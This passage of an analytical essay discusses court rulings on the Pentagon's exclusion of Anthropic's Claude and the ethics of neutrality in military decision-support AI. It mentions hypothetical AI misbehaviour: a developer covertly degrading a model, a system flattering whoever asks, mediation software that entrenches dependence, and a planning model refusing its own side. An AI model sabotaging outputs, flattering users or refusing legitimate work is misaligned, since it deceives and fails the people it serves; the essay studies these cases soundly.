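Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. Congress wrote section 3252 after senators worried in 2010 about attacks on military networks through a globalised technology industry. The section targets an adversary who might sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it. Lin concluded that this language refers to covert acts and hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by publicly insisting on a contract term.

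The 2018 Act also covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes him as concluding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, so on this reading even a well-meant restriction could count as manipulation. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

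Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 Act lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that in this context the word requires intentional subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not intend it to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions in an "honest and upfront" way. If motive is irrelevant, as the majority's reading implies, the Pentagon could seemingly exclude almost any developer of a language model, because they all shape what their models will and won't do. Henderson's reading avoids this problem. She also warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

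The judges also disagreed about procedure. Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and Lin found no sign that anyone had considered such measures. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. In the D.C. case, Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. He also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since responded to the evidence and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider.

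On free speech, Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, whereas Katsas found that they had excluded it for refusing a term they considered essential. The wording of the two laws does not explain this disagreement, and the timing cannot settle who was right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism. The scale of the government's response is better evidence, because a fear of sabotage in military systems does not explain a ban covering agencies with no military role, or an order that contractors cut all commercial ties. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for that order. But Lin was reviewing those measures as well as the designation, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which the failed negotiation more easily explains.

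Lin also cited behaviour that fitted poorly with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation, and the government later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. This evidence makes the description of Anthropic as a "hostile party" hard to believe, but it does not rule out a sincere concern, since officials could have feared Anthropic's influence over Claude and still wanted its products.

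Neither ruling obliges the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin's judgment removed the government-wide ban and the first designation, but left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. The second designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, and the D.C. Circuit had already declined in April to suspend it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a litigation database entry, quotes the judges comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial management of the military's AI supply during a war.

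### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports filings in support of the request from former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

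The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the split among the judges also makes a rehearing more plausible. The California judgment may face appeals too, so the legal position could remain unsettled for years.

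### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. The court record contains much less about those vendors' contracts than about Anthropic's. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that later reached the press, Amodei called this "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just won business his company had lost, and Lin did not rule on whether he was right.

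Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in March that military operations were not theirs to judge. Techdirt quotes a partial transcript in which he mentions the Iran strike and the Venezuela operation and adds, "You don't get to weigh in on that." His remarks were about particular operations, so they don't show that OpenAI accepted every lawful use. A company can agree on general limits in advance and still leave each operation to the government. Amodei himself said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

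If officials have followed the January memorandum, AI contracts since July should contain an "any lawful use" clause. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of the 2018 Act, the Pentagon might also be able to exclude a supplier that agreed to the clause but whose model still refused some lawful requests.

### Refusals, contract limits and hidden changes

The dispute involved three ways a developer's values can restrict a military user. Suppose an officer asks a model to plan an attack in which drones choose their own targets. If training or an automatic safeguard blocks the request, the model refuses, and the officer knows at once that they need another tool. If only a contract forbids the request, the model may produce a good plan, and the officer may not realise that using it breaks the agreement. If the developer has secretly altered the model, the officer gets a plan that looks complete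 but is worse than the unaltered model could have produced.

In the court record, both sides agreed that Anthropic's contract terms banned two uses and that the Pentagon wanted the bans removed.

Lin's order also contains one example of refusals, from outside the armed forces. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and nothing suggests the agency suspected malice. Lin did not say whether the refusals came from the model's training or from automatic safeguards. Her order describes no comparable refusal by Claude Gov. Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over terms, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

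The record contains no evidence of a hidden alteration. Lin called the risk that Anthropic would secretly poison its model "undisputedly hypothetical", and the government did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found any tampering. The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the exclusion without finding that tampering had occurred. It relied on what Anthropic could do through training and on the contract terms Anthropic had refused to accept.

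Neither court had to decide whether Claude's military advice was unintentionally biased. The Pentagon's tests could miss such bias, because comparing a new model with an older baseline does not reveal a bias they share. Comparing the model's answers with human responses would help only if the people did not have the same bias. Swapping the country names in a prompt could reveal bias for or against particular countries, and the Pentagon could run this test without Anthropic's permission or a new contract.

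## The argument that military AI should be neutral between states

People who want military AI to be neutral may mean that it should judge every state by the same standard of evidence, apply the same legal limits whoever is fighting, have no loyalty to any state, or not reflect its developer's views. A system can meet three of these demands and fail the fourth, so a good argument for one may not support the others.

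### Four senses of neutrality in one border crisis

Suppose two states, Arvia and Belmark, both claim a valley on their border. Arvian drones film 40 Belmark army vehicles driving towards the valley. An Arvian officer asks a decision-support system how likely an attack is, whether the army could lawfully bomb a fuel depot in Belmark with a family living next door, and what Arvia should do.

The system applies the same standard of evidence to both states if, given similar records, it would produce the same estimate for 40 Arvian vehicles driving towards Belmark as for 40 Belmark vehicles driving towards Arvia. If Belmark had attacked after three of its last four build-ups and Arvia after none, the estimates should differ, because a forecast has to be accurate. The system has to give the same weight to the same kind of fact about each state.

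Suppose an AI system helping an Arvian officer classifies a depot in Belmark as a lawful target. The system applies the same legal limits to both states if it would also classify an identical depot in Arvia as a lawful target for Belmark. It favours neither state if it would produce equally good plans for a Belmark officer. Its developer's views do not influence its advice if its ranking of the options depends only on the facts, the law and the user's goals.

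Each hypothetical system in the table fails one demand and meets the other three.

| System | What it does in the crisis | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained mostly on Arvian newspapers | Tells officers of both states that the Belmark column means a 60% chance of attack, and that an identical Arvian column would mean 30% | The same standard of evidence |
| Trained to please whoever asks | Tells each officer that their own strike on a depot is lawful and the enemy's identical strike is a crime | The same legal limits |
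| Built for Arvia's general staff | Reports facts and law accurately, then plans only for Arvia to keep the valley | Absence of loyalty |
| Trained by staff who dislike risk | Puts negotiation first for every user, even one who asked for the fastest military option | Absence of a developer's views |

Swapping the states' names would reveal the bias in the newspaper-trained system. To reveal it in the flattering system or the general staff's planner, a tester would also have to change the user's country. The risk-averse system would pass all these tests because it treats every state alike.

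### A mediator between states

In *TASRA*, a survey of ways AI could harm whole societies, Critch and Russell (2023) suggest that AI might reduce states' incentives to go to war by helping them agree on peace treaties or share control of powerful technology, though they call this a long shot. This comes close to an argument for neutral systems, because an AI that mediates between states could not be loyal to either side.

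Critch and Russell also identify a conflict between treating both sides fairly and getting them to sign an agreement. Suppose Arvia puts the chance of gas under the valley at 80% and Belmark puts it at 20%. A mediator proposes that Arvia take the whole valley if a survey finds gas and that Belmark take it if not. Each government believes it has an 80% chance of winning, so both prefer this bet to half the valley. If the mediator knows that Arvia's estimate is right, it is offering Belmark a deal that Belmark will probably regret. Critch and Russell think the only way to remove the conflict is to remove the difference in beliefs. If both governments trusted the same evidence, Belmark would refuse the bet and ask for half.

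In another of their scenarios, a company sells mediation software to many governments and trains it to maximise use. The software learns to settle small disputes while making treaties so complicated that no government can manage without it, and wars become more frequent. The software favours no state, but its developer's choice of what to reward harms all of them.

Critch and Russell do not say that an army's own planning software should be neutral. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, want shared norms for military AI that recognise that values differ around the world, but they warn that an "illusion of precision and neutrality" can mask moral disengagement. A case for neutrality in armies' own systems can be built from four premises taken from works written for other purposes.

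### Four premises for neutrality

The law of war imposes the same obligations on all parties, a principle the ICRC defines in *Equality of belligerents*. A country defending itself against invasion must spare civilians as carefully as the invader. Software that applies stricter rules to one state than to another therefore misstates the law.

States have ratified different treaties, however, so holding them to the same legal limits cannot always mean applying identical rules. If Belmark had ratified Protocol I and Arvia had not, a correct system would hold Belmark to some rules that do not bind Arvia, and hold both to customary law. The system has to work out each state's duties by the same method. This premise does not support the demand that the system have no loyalty to any state, since Arvia's military lawyers can apply the law correctly while working for Arvia.

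Country bias, which several tests have measured in language models, also makes advice worse for the state it favors. If software overrates a state's own troops, that state's generals may start a battle they will lose. Even a completely selfish government should therefore want its software to apply the same standard of evidence to friend and enemy.

Bias in one state's system can also endanger the other state, because it can lead both to mobilise. Suppose that, after the first vehicle movements, an impartial analyst would estimate a 30% chance that Arvia attacks Belmark and the same chance that Belmark attacks Arvia. Each army calls up its reserves when its software shows more than 45%, so with accurate software neither would do so. But if Arvia's software adds 20 percentage points to every estimate about Belmark, it shows 50%, and Arvia calls up its reserves. This raises the true chance of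 an Arvian attack to, say, 50%. Belmark's software shows that figure accurately, so Belmark calls up its own reserves. The true chance of a Belmark attack then also rises to 50%, and Arvia's software shows 70%.

This argument rests on reasoning rather than an empirical finding. In the simulated wars of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, one model controlled all the nations, so the simulations could not show what happens when rival states rely on systems with opposite biases. Accurate systems could also escalate a conflict if each served its own side. Critch and Russell warn that separate AI systems may end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party gains by working against the other although both would be better off if neither did. The same standard of evidence would stop the false alarm in the example, but it would not stop two well-informed armies from racing to mobilise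 first.

The last premise is that states which buy AI need to be able to trust it. According to the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025), Chinese president Xi Jinping has called for "complete self-reliance" in AI, and President Trump has promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world" in it. States that cannot train their own models have to buy from powers with such ambitions. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, predicts that American-led AI ethics will reflect American values, and says that rival powers' values may be irreconcilable.

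Developers have also moved closer to their own governments. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) recounts that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and that Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four Silicon Valley executives as lieutenant colonels. Scale AI advertised Defense Llama as "fine-tuned to support American national security missions", which would do little to reassure a foreign buyer with different missions.

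But a buyer doesn't need software that is neutral between itself and its enemies. If Arvia buys a planning system from a third country that wants Belmark's gas, Arvia needs to know that the system won't secretly put that country's interests first. *Contestable Military AI*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, similarly recommends that allies negotiate the values in their shared systems with one another and with developers. This requires them to agree openly on whose interests a system should serve, which is easier than making it neutral between states.

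### An adviser that serves its own state

The most obvious objection is that an army's adviser should want that army to succeed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* adds that strategy should ensure that a nation's actions embody its values. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of recommended practices for US national security departments, similarly begins with "Aligning Systems and Uses with American Values and the Rule of Law".

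The demand that military AI have no loyalty fails for an army's own planning software. Arvia's parliament pays for a system to help defend Arvia, and a system that was indifferent to whether Belmark conquered the country would be useless for that. A developer that imposed neutrality would also be exercising a private veto over a goal the government had chosen. But a government that wants to win still needs accurate estimates and correct legal advice.

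Loyal advice is more dangerous when ministers are deciding whether to start a war. In his 2006 lecture *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, the American philosopher Jeff McMahan considers a comparison with the courts. A defence lawyer may work for a client who is probably guilty, because an impartial court will hear both sides and decide. McMahan points out that no comparable procedure decides whether a state goes to war. In the United States the main check is approval by Congress, which he says presidents have evaded or obtained relatively easily.

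If a loyal system drafts only the case for war, Arvia's ministers may not hear the other side. They could reduce this danger by having a second system argue Belmark's case from the same evidence. The second system would still serve Arvia, because its purpose would be to protect Arvia from a bad decision.

### Whether neutrality is possible

A second objection is that no system can be fully neutral. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues that AI can embody moral values, against the view that all technology is necessarily neutral. This does not show that every system must favour one state over another.

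Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives an example that is harder to answer. Intelligence has linked an attack to a white van, and soldiers see a white van approaching. If they or their software treat it as a threat, they may kill an innocent family, and if they ignore it, they may miss a bomb. Setting an alert threshold involves the same trade-off, and Santoro argues that an army should settle this trade-off when it designs the system.

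The same choice arises in the border crisis. Even if an estimate of a 30% chance of attack is impartial, a red "threat" label based on it cannot be, because somebody decided that 30% was enough to trigger the label. Arvia might reasonably set a low threshold for Belmark's vehicles, since a surprise attack would harm it more than a false alarm. That threshold reflects Arvia's interests, and an Arvian officer should be able to see and change it.

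If full neutrality is out of reach, it is reasonable to aim for an approximation. This works well for questions of evidence and law, because a tester can swap the states in a scenario and measure how much the answers change. If the answers are split about evenly, the tester needs about 770 of them for each version of the scenario to measure the difference to within 5 percentage points, and about 4,800 to measure it to within 2 points. A defence ministry that can run the software automatically can easily collect that many.

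Approximating neutrality works less well for the developer's views, because every model keeps some preferences from its training, so there is no neutral model to compare against. A developer can disclose these preferences and let the user override them, but cannot show that none remain.

### Democracies and autocracies

Some people will object that a system shouldn't treat an elected government and a dictatorship alike. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that shared ethical principles for military AI reinforce "strategic democratic advantages". It also warns that allies who disagree about their responsibilities may become less willing to share risks or fight together. A democracy that follows this advice wants its alliance to be stronger than its autocratic rivals, so it has no reason to want AI that is neutral between them.

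McMahan gives a moral argument for treating states unequally. He accepts that people in a just institution can have good reason to carry out orders they disagree with, but denies that the Nazi army or Iraq's Republican Guard could impose any such duty. In 2006 he thought a Swedish soldier might reasonably trust the state's judgement about going to war, while soldiers in a great many other armies could not. If institutions differ this much, a developer could justifiably help one army and refuse another.

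The objection is much weaker when it comes to evidence. If democracies start fewer wars of a certain kind, an accurate forecast will already reflect that, and adding a bonus for being a democracy would count the same fact twice. McMahan himself warns that experience makes it unreasonable simply to trust a government about war, even an elected one. He cites the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which the Johnson administration treated as authority for war in Vietnam. A system that treated democracies' claims as true by default would be least useful to their citizens when their own government was misleading them.

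The objection also does not justify different legal limits. A child in Belmark is a civilian whether or not Belmark holds elections. Unequal treatment may not even benefit democracies. Some models recommended force more readily to the United States and Britain than to China or Russia, which does not benefit the democracies if restraint would serve them better.

### Whether soldiers on both sides are moral equals

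Suppose Belmark's army has now invaded and occupied half the valley. A system with no loyalty might help both armies equally or refuse to plan attacks for either. Refusal would favour Belmark despite looking impartial, because Belmark already holds the ground and needs only to stay there. Whether equal treatment is fair depends partly on whether soldiers who fight for a just cause have the same moral standing as those who fight for an unjust one, which is an old question in the ethics of war.

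In a passage of *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), reprinted in The Open University's *The moral equality of combatants*, the American political philosopher Michael Walzer describes enemy soldiers as "poor sods, just like me", trapped in a war they did not make, and calls them his "moral equals". In his view, soldiers have a licence to kill one another "without regard to which side they are on", though not to kill prisoners or the wounded. He bases this on mutual consent when soldiers choose to fight, and on "a shared servitude" when they are forced to. Walzer's view is orthodox today, but Reichberg (2013), in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, denies that the traditional theorists of just war expressly developed it.

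McMahan rejects both grounds. People who take up arms because someone has invaded their country have not consented to being killed. As for servitude, a man threatened with death unless he kills a stranger may deserve sympathy, but the threat gives him at best an excuse, not a right to kill. In *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), McMahan uses one of Walzer's own examples against him. A bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun cannot plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. McMahan thinks the same is true of soldiers who fight for an unjust cause. Arvia's defenders have done nothing to lose their right not to be attacked, so Belmark's soldiers wrong them by killing them, even if they obey every rule of war.

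Yet McMahan concludes that the laws of war "must be neutral" between the two sides, because everyone is better off if both keep the same rules. Most soldiers believe their cause is just, so both sides would use any extra permission meant for the just side. No court could fairly try a whole army for fighting an unjust war, the winners would be tempted to take revenge in the name of justice, and soldiers who expected punishment would be less willing to surrender.

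Walzer and McMahan therefore disagree about the morality of fighting but support the same legal limits for everyone. Their agreement is an unusually good reason to build equal limits into software. Walzer has objected that soldiers will not accept a rule just because it is useful, unless it also matches their sense of what is right. This is less of a problem for a program, which can apply a rule without moral motivation, though the officer reading its advice still needs it.

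Neither philosopher's argument supports a system that is indifferent between an invader and its victim. Walzer extends equality to soldiers because he sees them as victims of the war, and he says in the same passage that "there is no license for war-makers". Software is not a victim, and a system that advises ministers on whether to invade is helping the war-makers. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins bring moral equality into the debate about machines in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, but they ask whether it matters morally that a machine rather than a person kills a soldier, not which state the machine should serve.

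A defender of neutral AI could also argue that states might agree in advance to systems that help both sides equally, because they do not know whether they will be the attacker or the victim in their next war. McMahan answers a similar argument about soldiers. He says they would have more reason to agree on a rule requiring everyone to find out whether their cause was just, because there would be fewer unjust wars and fewer soldiers would die. By the same reasoning, states choosing in advance would do better with systems that gave every government an honest assessment of whether its planned war was lawful.

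### Software that refuses to help its own side

If soldiers should refuse to fight in unjust wars, perhaps software should refuse too. McMahan argues that a soldier who is unsure about the cause should lean towards refusing, because the moral risk of killing innocent people is greater (McMahan (2007), in *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants*). In Boston Review, Shannon French opposes his proposal for a right to refuse particular wars. She argues that he misrepresents both the military's role in society and soldiers' responsibility for foreign policy, and that the proposal could harm democracy and the people who serve.

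McMahan has some evidence that armies can still function when some soldiers refuse to serve. One group of Israeli soldiers refused to take part in the invasion of Lebanon in 1982, and another refused to serve in the Occupied Territories twenty years later. He saw no sign that this weakened Israel's ability to fight defensive wars. But those soldiers decided individually, and their colleagues could carry on without them. If an army's shared planning model refused, every headquarters would lose it on the same day. Uncertainty might favour refusal for a single soldier, but it does not clearly do so for the model, because a mistaken refusal during Belmark's invasion could leave the people of the valley undefended.

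Software could instead report the facts that bear on the justice of a war. McMahan lists some warning signs that an ordinary soldier can recognise: he is fighting in a foreign country that has not invaded anyone, his opponents live there, and the local people shelter them. A system could give ministers and commanders such facts, along with its legal assessment, and leave the decision to people who can be held responsible for it. This arrangement fits McMahan's view that soldiers should generally refuse to fight an unjust war but should not start a just one without orders.

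### Impartial facts and law with partisan goals

Despite these objections, military AI should still apply the same standard of evidence to every state. It should also apply the same legal limits, allowing for differences in states' treaty obligations. Requiring the AI to have no loyalty to any state is right for a mediator's system but wrong for an army's own planning system, where a narrower ban on hidden loyalties makes more sense. The requirement that the AI be free of its developer's views reduces to requiring that those views be disclosed and that users can override them.

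This suggests a compromise in which the system is impartial about facts and law but works towards its user's goals. In the border crisis, it would estimate the chance of attack at 30%, apply the same law to both depots, and recommend that the Arvian officer move two battalions to the eastern ridge as the best way to hold the valley. Belmark could use a system with the same facts and law to plan for the opposite goal.

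The compromise is attractive, but goals can influence the supposedly impartial parts. A report can be biased even if every sentence in it is true. If Belmark crossed the border 12 times last year and Arvia crossed it 11 times, an Arvian system might list only Belmark's crossings, because Arvian sensors point at Belmark. The remedy is to require the system to look for the same kinds of facts about both states and to flag where it has no data.

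The same pressure can affect legal advice. An officer who badly wants the valley will tend to rate the military advantage of a strike highly, and so accept more civilian harm. A useful check is whether the system would accept the same rating if Belmark were planning to bomb an identical depot in Arvia. If it would not, Arvia's goals have influenced how it applies the law.

An army could also use separate models for estimating and planning. One would estimate the chance of attack without any label showing which state had requested the estimate, and the other would use the result to plan for Arvia. This would prevent the planner's training from changing the estimate directly. However, if the first model's training data covered the region, it might still identify the two states from the terrain and their weapons.

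The hardest case for the compromise is a goal that is itself wrong. If Arvia wanted to seize Belmark's side of the valley, a system that applied only the law of war could produce an effective plan for an illegal invasion in which every target was lawful. Erskine and Miller argue that research on military AI has concentrated on the battlefield and neglected the decision to go to war, where the United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force with explicit exceptions. The law in the compromise therefore has to include the Charter, and the system would have to tell Arvia's ministers that the invasion was illegal before it planned anything. Whether it should then help them depends on the developer's or the state's own limits, which impartial facts and law cannot determine.

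### Who could verify it

Outsiders would struggle to confirm that any army had kept to the compromise. *Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box", in which the model is hard to interpret and military secrecy keeps outside investigators from examining it. The relationship between developer and army may add a third layer of opacity. According to the article, competing states also have little incentive to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

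Arvia's own testers are in the best position to check the facts. They have access to the system and a strong reason to find errors, because a false estimate could lose Arvia a war. They have less reason to look for errors in legal advice that permit more strikes. Allies would be better inspectors of the legal advice. They can refuse to share intelligence or join an operation until they have run their own tests, and CSET's warning about divided coalitions suggests they have an interest in doing so.

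Belmark would not believe Arvia's published results, and Arvia would never let Belmark inspect its planning software. But Belmark has a stake in the part that estimates the chance of an attack, since a false alarm in Arvia could start a war. The two states could agree to use the same model for that one task. Each could keep an identical copy and run as many swapped scenarios as it liked, without revealing its plans or goals. Each would still have to trust the other's generals to consult the agreed model in a crisis and not a private one.
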